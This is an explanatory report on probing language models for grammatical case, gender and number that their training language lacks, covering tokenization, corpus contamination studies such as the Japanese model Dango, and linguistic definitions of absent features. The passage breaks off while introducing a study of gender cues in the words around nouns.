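# Do Models Trained on One Language Represent Grammar That Language Lacks?

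## Grammatical features, language models and the question asked

ParsBERT, a language model from 2021, was trained on about 3.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Persian text. Persian nouns have no grammatical gender and almost no case, the system German uses to distinguish the man who sees from the man who is seen. A researcher can run a German sentence through ParsBERT, record the numbers the model computes for each word, and train a small classifier to guess the word's case from those numbers. In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) ran this kind of test on eight languages, including German, Arabic and Turkish.

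If the classifier does well, the model may have learned something from Persian that corresponds to German case. But German endings may also produce detectable patterns in any network that receives them, trained or untrained, or the Persian training text may have contained some German. A failure is no easier to interpret, because a model built for Persian script may process German spelling very badly, whatever it has learned about subjects and objects. This problem affects anyone who studies a model's internals. If a classifier can find German gender in a network whose training gave it no reason to learn gender, then finding a property in a network's activity is weak evidence that the network learned that property.

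### Case, gender, number and agreement

A grammatical feature is a grammatical property of words with a fixed set of values, such as singular and plural. A language marks a value when the form of the word or of an agreeing word shows it.

Number is the simplest example. English *man* is singular and *men* is plural, and the verb changes with the noun, as in *the man was tired* and *the men were tired*.

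According to Kibort's *Case*, case expresses the syntactic or semantic function of the element that carries it. In German, *der Hund sieht den Mann* (the.NOM dog sees the.ACC man) means "the dog sees the man". The nominative article *der* marks the subject and the accusative article *den* marks the object, so the dog is still the subject when the order changes to *den Mann sieht der Hund*. English uses word order to distinguish subject from object and keeps case only in pronouns such as *he* and *him*. Turkish marks case with an ending. In *eve gidiyor* (house.DAT is-going, "she is going home"), the final *-e* of *eve* means "to".

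Gender sorts nouns into classes, and the evidence for those classes is the form of other words in the sentence. Corbett, in *Number of Genders*, gives an example from Russian, where the verb "lay" takes a different form after each of three nouns: *žurnal ležal* (the magazine lay), *kniga ležala* (the book lay), *pis'mo ležalo* (the letter lay). Only the type of noun differs between the three, so Russian has three genders: masculine, feminine and neuter. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has separate words for "boy" and "girl" but no gender, because no other word in the sentence changes to match. A noun's ending doesn't always show its gender, since Russian *djadja* ("uncle") ends in *-a* like *kniga* but is masculine.

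Agreement is the matching itself, which the Surrey Morphology Group describes as grammatical information expressed in the "wrong place". *A Systematic Analysis of Morphological Content in BERT Models for Multiple Languages* (Edmiston 2020) gives the French example *les grands garçons sont tous allés* (the.PL tall.PL boys.PL are.PL all.PL gone.PL, "the tall boys all left"). All six words are marked as plural, though the only fact about number they express is that there are several boys.

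A noun usually has one gender, fixed in the lexicon, so a classifier could in principle do well on gender by memorising nouns. Memorising nouns would not be enough for case, which varies from sentence to sentence, most often because a verb or preposition requires it. This difference affects every later experiment. According to Kibort and Corbett's *Gender*, every gender system has some basis in meaning, often sex or animacy, but in many languages the form of the noun decides the rest. In Russian, nouns for men and women take their gender from sex, while most others take it from their inflectional class. A Persian text can convey that somebody is an uncle, but it has nothing that corresponds to the neuter gender of the Russian word for a letter.

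The languages that come up most often in this report differ as follows, in the classification that Basirat and colleagues use.

| Language | Case | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Persian | none, with one disputed exception | none |
| Turkish | six or more cases | none |
| Japanese | particles after the noun | none |
| English | pronouns only | pronouns only |
| French | pronouns only | masculine, feminine |
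| German | four cases | masculine, feminine, neuter |
| Russian | six cases | masculine, feminine, neuter |

The Persian exception is *-rā*, which follows certain objects and which some linguists analyse as a leftover accusative. Whether Japanese particles count as case depends on the definition. Kibort counts only inflection, while other linguists also include separate words or even positions in the clause. Persian has no grammatical gender, and neither do most of the languages in Corbett's sample (144 of 256).

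### Syncretism

German articles do not pair off neatly with cases and genders. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing*, set out the definite articles for the singular:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German singular definite article has six forms for twelve combinations of gender and case. This is an example of syncretism, in which one form serves two or more grammatical values. *Der* is masculine nominative in *der Mann schläft* ("the man sleeps"), feminine dative in *ich helfe der Frau* ("I help the woman"), and also the feminine genitive form. A reader needs to know the noun's gender and its role in the sentence to tell which is meant.

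The forms still reveal a good deal about case and gender. Suppose all twelve combinations were equally common and somebody had to guess the case from the article alone. *Dem* is always dative and *des* always genitive, and for the other forms the guesser picks one of the possible cases. The guess would be right for 8 of the 12 combinations, or 67%, compared with 25% for a blind guess among four cases. Guessing gender the same way would be right for 9 of the 12, or 75%, compared with 33%. So a classifier can score far above chance on German case using only the spelling of an article.

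Languages vary in how much of this ambiguity they have. Edmiston drew word samples to test seven grammatical features, including case, gender and tense. In these samples, 26.0% of the German examples had an ambiguous form, compared with 14.1% of the Russian and 6.1% of the Spanish.

### What happens to a sentence inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which a tokenizer cuts from the text using a fixed vocabulary that the developers build before they train the model. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic method, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Rare words therefore end up split into several tokens, while frequent words stay whole. Words that carry a lot of grammar also tend to be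 split more, because their endings make them longer. In Acs and colleagues' data, the tokenizer of multilingual BERT, a model trained on 104 languages, produced an average of 1.9 tokens per word overall and 3.1 for the words whose grammar they tested. ParsBERT's vocabulary comes from Persian-script text, so its tokenizer splits a German word into small fragments, if the vocabulary has the word's letters at all.

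The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token using the vectors of the other tokens in the sentence, so a token's vector comes to depend on its context. The *der* of *der Mann* and the *der* of *der Frau* start from the same entry in the vocabulary, but after a few layers their vectors differ. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden vector. ParsBERT has 12 layers and hidden vectors of 768 numbers, the standard dimensions of the smaller BERT models. Counting the input vector, each token has 13 vectors, or 9,984 numbers in which to look for case. When a word consists of several tokens, the researcher has to combine their vectors; Edmiston averaged them.

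In this literature, "neuron" can mean one element of a hidden vector, and each ParsBERT layer has 768 of these. It can also mean one unit in a feed-forward layer, a part of each transformer layer that processes every token's vector separately. A count of "gender neurons" means little unless the reader knows which kind the researchers counted.

BERT and its relatives learn by filling in blanks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the procedure in *Masked Language Models*. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a mask marker. For each chosen position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, so the penalty for a probability of 1/8 is three times that for 1/2. Other models, including those behind chatbots, predict the next token from only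 the preceding ones and are usually much larger. The original BERT has about 100 million parameters, and the largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 405 billion.

The difference matters for German articles because the article comes before its noun. A masked model can use the later word *Mann* to fill the gap with *der*. A next-token model often has to predict the article before the noun that determines its gender has appeared, so Drechsel and colleagues had to add a separate article classifier to the next-token models in their study.

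Training also gives a reason to expect that a Persian model won't represent gender. When the program masks an article in German text, a model that represents the noun's gender can assign more probability to the correct form and receive a smaller penalty. Grammatical gender never helps a model fill a blank in a Persian sentence, though information about which noun is the subject often does.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label, such as a noun's gender, from a model's hidden vectors, without changing the model. If the probe does well on words it was not trained on, the vectors contain information that correlates with the label, though what counts as doing well depends on the scoring method.

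### Where the labels come from

A probe needs text with each word already labelled. Most of the studies here take theirs from Universal Dependencies, a project in which more than 600 contributors annotate sentences from many languages under a shared scheme. The scheme covers parts of speech, grammatical features and the links between words, and each annotated collection is called a treebank. The project began with 10 treebanks in 10 languages in January 2015 and had reached 339 treebanks in 186 languages by November 2025, according to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*. *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026) describes the May 2026 release, which holds 2.3 million sentences and about 38 million words.

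Acs and colleagues turned these annotations into 247 probing tasks in 42 languages. Each task combines a language, a part of speech and a grammatical feature. For example, one item in the task for English verbs and tense is the sentence "I read your letter yesterday", with *read* as the target word and "past" as the answer. The context is needed to identify the tense because *read* is spelled the same way in the present.

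Basirat and colleagues used the parallel treebanks, a subset containing the same 1,000 news and Wikipedia sentences translated into each language. Because the content is the same, a difference between the German and Turkish results is less likely to come from the topic.

Labels from the shared scheme are still not equivalent across languages. Universal Dependencies' *Universal features* treats case mainly as a matter of affixes on nouns and the words that agree with them, but lets annotators label prepositions or postpositions for case in languages whose nouns have no such affixes. For English, the *Case* guidelines confine the label to some personal pronouns. *You* is labelled "nominative" as a subject and "accusative" as an object, although its form is the same, so the label records only its role. An older French version of the *Case* page lists four labelled tokens in the whole treebank,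 all from borrowed phrases. Gender labels are far more common in French. In the parallel treebank, 51% of all French tokens have one, including every noun, according to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*. Acs and colleagues left Japanese out because it lacked suitable labels. Predicting case therefore involves nouns, articles and adjectives in German but only a handful of pronouns in English, so a higher score in English need not mean that a model handles English case better.

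### Three versions of the question

A researcher who looks for German case in a Persian model could be after any of three things.

One question is whether the model's hidden vectors for German sentences differ by case in a way that a probe can detect. Testing this requires labelled German text and a probe, but no Persian text. A positive answer may be weak evidence of learning, because the spelling of the articles already separates many of the cases, and spelling differences can survive into the hidden vectors of a network that has learned nothing about case.

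Another question is whether the model represents who did what to whom when it processes Persian, which conveys those roles through word order, prepositions and *-rā*. The test sentences have to be Persian, labelled for subject and object rather than nominative and accusative. There is less to look for with gender. A Persian model may well separate "uncle" from "sister", but the Persian pronoun *u* covers both "he" and "she", and most of what decides German or Russian gender has no Persian equivalent.

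Another question is whether training on Persian helps a model learn German. To test this, researchers can continue training the Persian model on German and measure how much German text it needs before it fills in the articles correctly, then do the same with a model that starts from random weights. If the Persian model needs less text, it learned something from Persian that is useful for German. That could be a grasp of subjects and objects, or something as general as using nearby words.

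An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. ParsBERT could separate subjects from objects very well in Persian, yet a probe on German could still fail because the tokenizer breaks German words into fragments. A probe could also score well on a foreign language by using word endings that have no bearing on how the model processes Persian. And a model might learn German gender quickly even if no probe finds German gender in it beforehand. Basirat and colleagues explain their results partly by saying that the model has learned abstract syntactic roles from Persian. That is a claim about how the model handles Persian, but they tested it only on foreign text.

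## When a model counts as trained on one language

A monolingual model is a language model whose developers intended its training text to be in one language. The definition uses intent because an outsider can rarely establish more than that. Training corpora contain billions of words, mostly from the web, and nobody reads them in full. Contamination is text in other languages that remains in such a corpus. If a Persian corpus contained enough German, a model could learn German case from the German text rather than from the Persian.

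Some models that researchers treat as monolingual fail even this loose definition. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of models in different languages and described all of them as strictly monolingual. One of the larger models was the Italian Minerva-1B. Its developers deliberately trained it on equal amounts of Italian and English, 100 billion tokens each (Orlando, Moroni and colleagues, 2024, *Minerva LLMs*).

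The main models in the same study come much closer to being trained on one language. They belong to Goldfish, a family of small models for 350 languages, each trained on its own single-language corpus. Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 lines from each corpus they used and ran them through GlotLID, a program that predicts the language of a line. In the corpora for their main analysis, at most 0.1% of the lines were English. GlotLID labelled 97.4% of the German lines as German and, with high confidence, 0.10% as some other language. The labels for the remaining 2.5% or so were doubtful. A German corpus of 1,000 MB might therefore contain 1 MB of foreign text, or as much as 26 MB if every doubtful line were foreign. The lower figure is probably closer, because language identifiers also mislabel text that is in the right language. GlotLID labelled only 84.4% of the Arabic lines as Standard Arabic,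 and nearly all the rest were Standard Arabic mislabelled as a dialect.

Zhou and colleagues studied only models of up to about a billion parameters because, they write, most larger models marketed as monolingual still have measurable amounts of other languages in their training data.

### Foreign text in English corpora

Around 2021, several groups reported that English models transferred surprisingly well to languages they had supposedly never seen. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, checked the training text for other languages. They ran the language identifier fastText on every line of five English corpora and on the first 50 million examples of a sixth, C4, and counted a line as foreign if fastText identified another language with confidence above 0.6. Every corpus contained foreign text,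 from about 300,000 tokens in BookCorpus, a collection of books, to an estimated 406 million in C4, a web corpus already filtered to keep only English.

Whether a model is monolingual enough depends on which language the researcher wants to test. Non-English text made up only about 0.05% of the training data of the original BERT, which learned from Wikipedia and books. It made up 0.22% for T5, a model trained on C4, and 0.78% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. But RoBERTa's 0.78% amounted to 222 million tokens, spread very unevenly across languages. Albanian had the most, with 42.5 million tokens that came almost entirely from one news corpus. German had 37.8 million, and Persian had about 37,000. RoBERTa might therefore pass as a model that has hardly seen Persian, but not as one that has hardly seen German.

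Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus to check for identification errors. In C4, only 4 of the 200 were errors. In Stories, a corpus of narrative text, 77 were errors, of which 55 were plain English and 22 contained no natural language. The program often mistook non-standard English spelling for another language, as in a line from BookCorpus about buzzards circling "ova dem trees". The estimates are thus fairly reliable for the big web corpora, which hold most of the foreign text. But reading flagged lines can't reveal foreign text that fastText missed, so the counts would omit a German phrase inside a line it classified as English.

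Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested whether the leaked text made a difference. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the final layer of each model, in more than 50 languages. They then correlated the ranking of languages by probe accuracy with their ranking by amount of leaked text, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. They also correlated probe accuracy with each language's syntactic distance from English. A negative correlation here means that accuracy tends to be higher for languages closer to English.

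| Model | Correlation with leaked text | Correlation with distance from English |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 0.67 | −0.30 |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| BERT, base | 0.34 | −0.33 |
| T5, base | 0.13 | −0.27 |

For RoBERTa, the amount of leaked text predicts accuracy much better than similarity to English does. For BERT, the two predict it about equally well. For T5, the correlation between leaked text and accuracy is too small to distinguish from zero. These are only correlations, and the rankings might agree for other reasons. For example, a language that appears often on English websites may also have a larger treebank, and a probe trained on more sentences tends to be more accurate.

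### Unknown tokens

Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute the weaker results for BERT and T5 partly to their tokenizers. When either tokenizer can't build a character or word from its vocabulary, it substitutes a single "unknown" marker. RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it can represent any string without the marker.

Tokenizers can lose much of a text written in a non-Latin script. On Wikipedia text, T5's tokenizer turned 42% of Persian tokens into the unknown marker, and BERT's did the same to 60% of Korean tokens. The T5 probe got only 46% of Persian parts of speech right, whereas giving every word its most frequent tag would have got 92%. With so many tokens lost, T5 would have done badly on this test however much Persian it had seen in training. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer controlled for languages in non-Latin scripts, the correlation between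 T5's performance and the amount of leaked text rose from 0.13 to 0.31.

Unknown tokens can also make a model look better than it is. Blevins and Zettlemoyer scored the models' predictions of masked words in bits per character, where lower is better. BERT scored 1.29 on English and 0.78 on Korean, but more than half of the Korean text had been reduced to the unknown token, so BERT could score well by predicting that token repeatedly.

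Both problems matter for case and gender. If a tokenizer replaces German *dem* and *den* with the unknown marker, the model receives identical input for a dative and an accusative article, and a probe can separate them only by the surrounding words. If the vocabulary includes only one of the two, a probe can separate dative from accusative perfectly just by detecting the marker, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents grammar.

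Even without unknown tokens, the tokenizer can favour some foreign languages over others. The probe on T5, nominally an English model, was slightly more accurate on German than the probe on multilingual BERT (92.9% against 92.0%). But C4 contains millions of tokens of German, and T5's developers built its tokenizer on English mixed with French, German and Romanian. That tokenizer uses an average of 1.85 tokens per German word, compared with 2.21 for BERT's.

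### Dango and its unfiltered twin

Training the same model again on clean text would settle what contamination does. Blevins and Zettlemoyer proposed this but thought controlling the language of a corpus at scale was nearly impossible. Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since done something close to this for Japanese in *Dango*. They wanted a model that makes the mistakes of a Japanese speaker learning English, so they needed one that didn't already know English. Dango is a next-token model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on text from the Japanese part of an existing corpus, mostly web pages and archived PDF files.

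Their filtering has three stages:

- A character filter drops a document if too many of its characters fall outside a permitted set, which includes Japanese script, Chinese characters, Latin letters and common symbols. This removes Russian and Arabic, for example. The main text gives the limit as 1% of characters and the appendix as 0.1%.
- An English filter deletes any line with more than four English words in a row, more than 20 Latin letters, or more than 40% Latin letters. It ignores lines with fewer than eight Latin letters. If it deletes more than 5% of a document's lines, the whole document goes.
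- A Chinese filter deletes any line containing a character from a list of those typical of Chinese and not of Japanese, and drops the document if more than 0.1% of its lines go.

Together the filters removed 29% of the documents, mostly because of the English in them, cutting the corpus from 592 billion tokens to 376 billion. Matta and colleagues trained Dango on 100 billion tokens of the filtered corpus. They also trained a second model of the same size and design on the unfiltered corpus.

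They used minimal pairs to test how much English each model had picked up. A model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "the boys are tired", than to a minimally different ungrammatical one, such as "the boys is tired" (*BLiMP-RO*, 2026). The English pairs came from *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), which was generated automatically from treebanks and covers agreement of subjects with verbs and participles. Japanese verbs don't change with the number of the subject, so Japanese text contains no direct examples of this agreement.

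The unfiltered twin chose the grammatical sentence in 91.7% of the pairs. Dango's accuracy stayed near 65% even after 100 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50%. If each model reliably got some pairs right and chose at random on the rest, the reliable share would be 83% for the twin and about 30% for Dango. The two models did about equally well on Japanese grammar, so the filtering hadn't simply produced a worse model.

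The unfiltered twin handles English agreement well, but Dango, which was trained without the English text, lacks most of that ability. A researcher who had only the twin, and knew only that its developers had trained it on a Japanese corpus, might conclude that training on Japanese, which has no such agreement, gives a model a general notion of agreement that it then applies to English. The comparison with Dango makes that very hard to believe. When a model handles agreement that its main training language lacks, it may have learned it from text in another language in the corpus.

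The comparison covers only one pair of languages and one property, with one training run per condition, and it tests the models' choices between sentences, not their hidden vectors. The filters also removed a lot of Japanese text, including about 31% of Japanese Wikipedia articles, so the two models differ in more than their exposure to English. The comparison is still much stronger evidence about contamination than a correlation across languages, because the researchers changed the training text themselves.

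Removing only the pages that mix languages would not be enough either. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on English plus French, German or Spanish, with and without the roughly 2% of documents that contained both languages. Without those documents, the models' average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Putting back only the documents with parallel translations raised it to 20.2. Scores on tests of understanding and reasoning in each language changed by at most 4%. The models therefore needed parallel translations to translate well, but they learned to understand each language about as well from pages written entirely in it. Those models saw 60 billion tokens of each language, so the result doesn't show how little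 foreign text is enough.

### What the filter lets through

Dango's 65% is above chance, perhaps because the filtering rules left some English grammar in its training data. Loanwords in Japanese script, brand names such as *Excel*, and single words such as *ok* are harmless for this purpose. But the filter also allows up to four English words in a row, which is enough to show agreement. "The dogs are sleeping" has four words and 18 letters, so it would survive in a line that was otherwise mostly Japanese. Matta and colleagues give "Reasons I Love You", from an article about a pop song, as an example of what remains.

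Dango's English looks like it was learned from such scraps. The researchers further trained the model on Japanese instructions, which included a few translation examples, and asked it to translate a sentence about visiting a café with cute dogs. It produced "I am beautiful dog." A longer request led to repetitive nonsense containing "He is" and "you are not". The output is poor English, but the verb agrees with its pronoun in all three fragments. A model that has learned common pairs like these could get some of the test items right without a general rule for matching verbs to subjects, but it would have trouble when several words separate the two. This fits a score of 65%, although Matta and colleagues don't break the score down by the distance between subject and verb.

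The tokenizer can also bring in information from another language. Dango uses one that other developers built for a bilingual model, with a vocabulary of 99,584 tokens covering both Japanese and English. Its way of splitting English text into useful pieces was derived from English text, although Dango had to learn the vectors for these pieces from scratch. This tokenizer helps a probing study because a failure to find English number in the model couldn't be due to badly split words. However, a token can be in the vocabulary but hardly ever occur in the filtered corpus, in which case its vector contains almost nothing that the model learned from text. The unknown-token rate would be zero even though the word was almost absent from the training data.

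### Dango's English lessons

In the second stage of the project, Matta and colleagues taught Dango English. They had GPT-5.2 write about 9,900 short lessons, each about one English word, and used 8,938 of them for training. A lesson explains the word in Japanese, gives an English example sentence with its translation, and comments on the grammar. After the full course, Dango scored 21.6 BLEU when translating the hardest test sentences from Japanese into English. Its translations often kept the main meaning but had frequent mistakes in grammar and wording.

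Dango's mistakes were more like those of Japanese learners than its unfiltered twin's were. Matta and colleagues measured how differently errors were spread over seven areas of grammar, with 0 meaning no difference. Compared with essays by Japanese learners, Dango scored 0.011 and the twin 0.030. Dango was slightly closer to Korean learners, at 0.009. Matta and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of Japanese and Korean, which is plausible, but the error pattern is then not specific to Japanese speakers.

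After only about nine thousand example sentences, repeated three times, Dango went from "I am beautiful dog" to rough but understandable translation. The German that leaked into RoBERTa's training data was far more text, at 37.8 million tokens. The two amounts aren't equivalent, because lessons teach a language much more efficiently than stray sentences in a web crawl. Still, it would be rash to dismiss a few million foreign tokens as harmless contamination because they make up only 0.1% of a corpus. Other experiments on teaching a model a second language test how much the first one helps.

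### What a study should report

A study that claims to find a grammatical feature in a model whose language lacks it should first check the model's training corpus for other languages. It should count the tokens in each language it tests rather than rely on percentages, because even 0.1% of a billion-token corpus is a million tokens. The check should also cover related languages, since a model could learn about gender from stray French text and then do better on German.

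The audit depends on the accuracy of its language identifier. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label web text in 109 languages and tested eight identifiers on it. GlotLID averaged 96.5 out of 100 on clean, translated text but 68.6 on the web text, though the two sets of languages partly differed. Even on 76 languages that most of the tools cover, GlotLID mislabelled about 0.1% of the lines in other languages as a given language. A Persian corpus with no German could therefore appear to contain 0.1% German, which is about the level of contamination that matters. Somebody has to read a sample of the flagged lines, as Blevins and Zettlemoyer did, and also a sample of the lines that passed. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found plenty of English in pages in other languages, often standard website text such as "Related Articles".

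For the test sentences, the study should give the unknown-token rate and the number of tokens per word in each language, and preferably for each grammatical value. If 5% of nominative articles and 40% of dative articles become unknown tokens, a probe can use that difference to tell the cases apart. It also helps to know how often the tokens in the test sentences occur in the training corpus, since a model can't have learned much about a token that wasn't in its training data.

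The remaining check is a behavioural test in the foreign language, with minimal pairs like those for Dango. MultiBLiMP covers only agreement, so a study of German case would need its own pairs, for instance with *der Mann* and *den Mann* as the object of the same verb. If a supposedly Persian model chose correctly nine times out of ten, the most likely explanation would be that its training data contained German, and a successful probe would no longer be surprising. A score near chance is weaker evidence that the data contained no German. A model may have been trained on foreign text but retained too little of it to choose the right sentence, and the timing of that training can also matter. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), models given all their parallel translations at the start of training learned to translate, then lost the ability completely once that text ran out.

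Researchers who can afford it can train a second model on the same data with other languages filtered out, then run the same probe on both models. Dango's first stage took about 26 hours on 32 graphics processors, and a model the size of BERT has less than a tenth as many parameters. If the probe finds German case equally well in a Persian model after German is removed from the training data, contamination is no longer a good explanation, but the spelling of the German articles could still be one.

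## When a grammatical feature counts as absent from a language

A model trained on a Persian corpus with every line of German removed would see no German case, but it might see something like case in Persian itself. How much it could learn depends on how Persian lacks the feature, and there are at least four possibilities.

| In the language | Example | What its text could teach a model |
|---|---|---|
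| No word form shows the distinction | Gender in Mandarin | At most things that correlate with it, such as sex |
| A few forms still show it | *He* and *him* in English, *-rā* in Persian | The distinction itself, where those forms occur |
| No form shows it, but readers infer it | Number of most Mandarin nouns | The meaning, from context |
| There is neither a form nor a meaning to infer | Whether "letter" is neuter, for a speaker of Persian | Nothing |

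Most Mandarin nouns have no form for number or gender. A reader of Mandarin can often still work out whether a noun refers to one table or several, but could not work out from anything about a table that the French noun for it is feminine.

### Missing forms and remnants

*Word embedding and neural network on grammatical gender* (Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat, 2020) compares French, which has gender agreement, with Mandarin, which has none. When the noun in French *un grand livre est tombé* ("a big book fell") is changed to *table*, the article, adjective and participle change too, giving *une grande table est tombée* ("a big table fell"). In the Mandarin versions, the adjective and the verb stay the same.

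Mandarin puts a classifier between a numeral and a noun, and the choice of classifier depends on the noun. A book takes *ben*, which is used for volumes, and a table takes *zhang*, which is used for flat things. Linguists treat classifiers as a different system from gender. Still, sorting nouns into classes would help a model predict Mandarin classifiers, so anyone who found noun classes in a model trained on Mandarin would have to rule out classifiers as the explanation before calling those classes gender.

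English is a poor example of a language without case because its pronouns still mark case. A masked model trained on English often has to choose between *he* and *him*, and it can choose better if it tracks subjects and objects.

Persian is closer to having no case, but it has the object marker *-rā*. *Ketāb xaridam* (book bought.I) means "I bought a book" or "I bought books", and *ketāb-rā xaridam* means "I bought the book". Definite objects require the marker and many other objects go without it, so linguists disagree about what it expresses. In *Another look at Persian rā*, Karimi and Smith analyse it as accusative case combined with specificity, and discuss uses where the marked phrase isn't a direct object. In *The meaning of the Persian object marker rā*, Jasbi argues that its core contribution is information that the speaker presupposes. For example, *sandali-ro* ("chair" with the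 colloquial form of the marker) implies that there is at least one chair.

On either account, a model that has learned when to expect *-rā* has learned something about objects mixed with something about definiteness. If a probe used this knowledge to find German accusatives, it should do better on *den Mann* ("the man") than on *einen Mann* ("a man"), because Persian often leaves the marker off indefinite objects. It should also do worse on the German dative, because Persian usually introduces the recipient with the preposition *be* ("to"), so *-rā* would be little help.

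### Number in Mandarin

The Mandarin noun *gou* can mean "dog" or "dogs". *Gou hen congming* means "dogs are intelligent", *wo kandao gou* means "I saw a dog" or "I saw dogs", and *gou paozou le* means "the dog ran away" or "the dogs ran away". In the last sentence the noun has to be definite, although Mandarin has no word for "the".

Liu, Chen and van Deemter (2024), in *Computational Modelling of Plurality and Definiteness in Chinese Noun Phrases*, measured how far context settles such questions by training classifiers to label Chinese noun phrases as singular or plural and as definite or indefinite. They needed far more labelled phrases than people could annotate by hand, so they took the labels from English translations. They used 5% of a collection of 4.39 million sentence pairs from television subtitles. A program aligned the words of each pair and matched a Chinese noun phrase with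 an English one only if each was the other's best match. The Chinese phrase then received the English phrase's label. It counted as plural, for example, if the English noun was plural or came with a number above one.

This produced about 124,000 labelled phrases, 76% of them singular. Liu and colleagues counted a phrase as expressing number explicitly if it contained a numeral or a classifier, and only 12.4% did. Definiteness was explicit in 15.9%. They did not count the suffix *-men*, which grammars used to describe as a plural ending, as expressing number. About 9% of the nouns with it were singular in the English translation.

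The classifiers ranged from logistic regression, which used only sequences of up to four words, to BERT-type models. The table gives each classifier's accuracy. For number, it also gives the average of the percentage of singular phrases and the percentage of plural phrases that the classifier got right. The top row is derived from the label counts in the test data.

| Method | Number, accuracy | Number, average of singular and plural | Definiteness, accuracy |
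|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner label | 76.4% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Logistic regression | 81.6% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| BiLSTM, an older type of network | 83.5% | 70.9% | 76.8% |
| Multilingual BERT | 85.2% | 77.0% | 80.7% |
| Chinese BERT | 85.7% | 78.0% | 81.7% |

All the trained classifiers beat the simple guess, so the sentence around a noun phrase contains information about its number and definiteness. Most of that information seems to be nearby. When Liu and colleagues also gave BERT the neighbouring sentences, its scores fell, perhaps because the extra text made the relevant clues harder to pick out. Multilingual BERT, which was trained on other languages that leave a lot to context, such as Japanese and Korean, did no better than the Chinese model.

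Native speakers found the task hard too. Liu and colleagues had two annotators label each of 200 unlabeled phrases. The two annotators agreed with each other on number for 88.5% of the phrases and on definiteness for 75.5%. Both matched the English-derived label for 74% of the phrases on number and 53% on definiteness. At least one matched it for 85.5% on number and 77.5% on definiteness. An average annotator therefore matched the label about 80% of the time for number and 65% for definiteness. Chinese BERT did better on both, though on a different and much larger sample.

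BERT probably did better than the Chinese-speaking annotators because it had learned how English speakers would label Chinese noun phrases, not because it understood the phrases better. For instance, the annotators regarded many uncountable nouns as plural, but the English translations of those nouns are singular. BERT could learn such conventions from more than 100,000 labelled examples, while the annotators had none. The Chinese subtitles were also translated from English, so they may follow English more closely than ordinary Chinese does.

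### Why fine-tuning doesn't show what a model already represented

The BERT scores come from fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues added an output layer and continued to train the whole model on the labelled phrases, which changed its hidden vectors. They did not train a separate probe on the vectors of the unchanged model. A high score after fine-tuning shows that the sentences contain clues to number and that BERT can learn to use them from labelled examples. It doesn't show that BERT distinguished singular from plural nouns before fine-tuning.

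Fine-tuning could bring two Chinese models to 86% even if only one of them had learned during its original training to represent whether each noun refers to one thing or several. The other might represent only which words occur and how they relate to one another, which is enough to learn the distinction from the labels. Logistic regression had no earlier training on Chinese text, and it still reached 81.6%.

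BERT's lead over the other methods shows that its original training helped with the task. But that training may have provided only a general ability to combine the words of a sentence, without a representation of number. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the model's weights fixed, train a probe on the hidden vectors and compare the result with an untrained control. Even then, the probe itself might learn to infer number from nearby words such as "both" or "every". This problem affects probes in general, and there are ways to measure it.

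### The part of gender that has a meaning

With number, there is at least a fact for the reader to infer. With gender, there is such a fact for some nouns but not others, and the proportion depends on the language. Corbett's *Systems of Gender Assignment* counts 53 languages in a sample of the world's languages that assign gender by meaning alone and 59 that use both meaning and form.

Kannada, a language of southern India, assigns gender by meaning. Nouns for men are masculine, nouns for women are feminine, and nearly all others are neuter, including those for infants and animals. Nouns for gods, demons and heavenly bodies are also masculine or feminine; "moon", for example, is masculine. Persian text contains plenty of information on which nouns refer to men and which to women, so a probe could predict Kannada gender very well from a model trained only on Persian.

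Russian would be much harder, because the nouns whose gender doesn't come from sex, which Corbett calls the semantic residue, fall into all three genders. "Chair" is masculine, "stool" is feminine and "armchair" is neuter. Russian also has two words for "car", masculine *avtomobil'* and feminine *mašina*, so a model couldn't work out the gender of either word from what it knows about cars.

Linguists call this part of gender arbitrary because it doesn't follow from meaning, but it is still predictable. Corbett writes that in the languages linguists have studied carefully, rules of meaning and form together give the right gender for at least 85% of nouns. In Russian, the clues that don't come from meaning are mostly in the noun's case endings, which a model trained on Persian has never seen. So absence is better defined by comparing the training language with a particular language that has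 the feature. Persian lacks gender, but it has most of what a model would need for Kannada gender and little of what it would need for Russian gender.

### Gender in the words around a noun

Even in a noun's own language, its gender may show mainly through agreement. Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, tested this in nine languages, including Spanish, Russian and Hebrew. Some psychologists had proposed that people describe an object differently when its name is feminine. If they do, the words near a noun should indicate its gender even after all agreement is removed.

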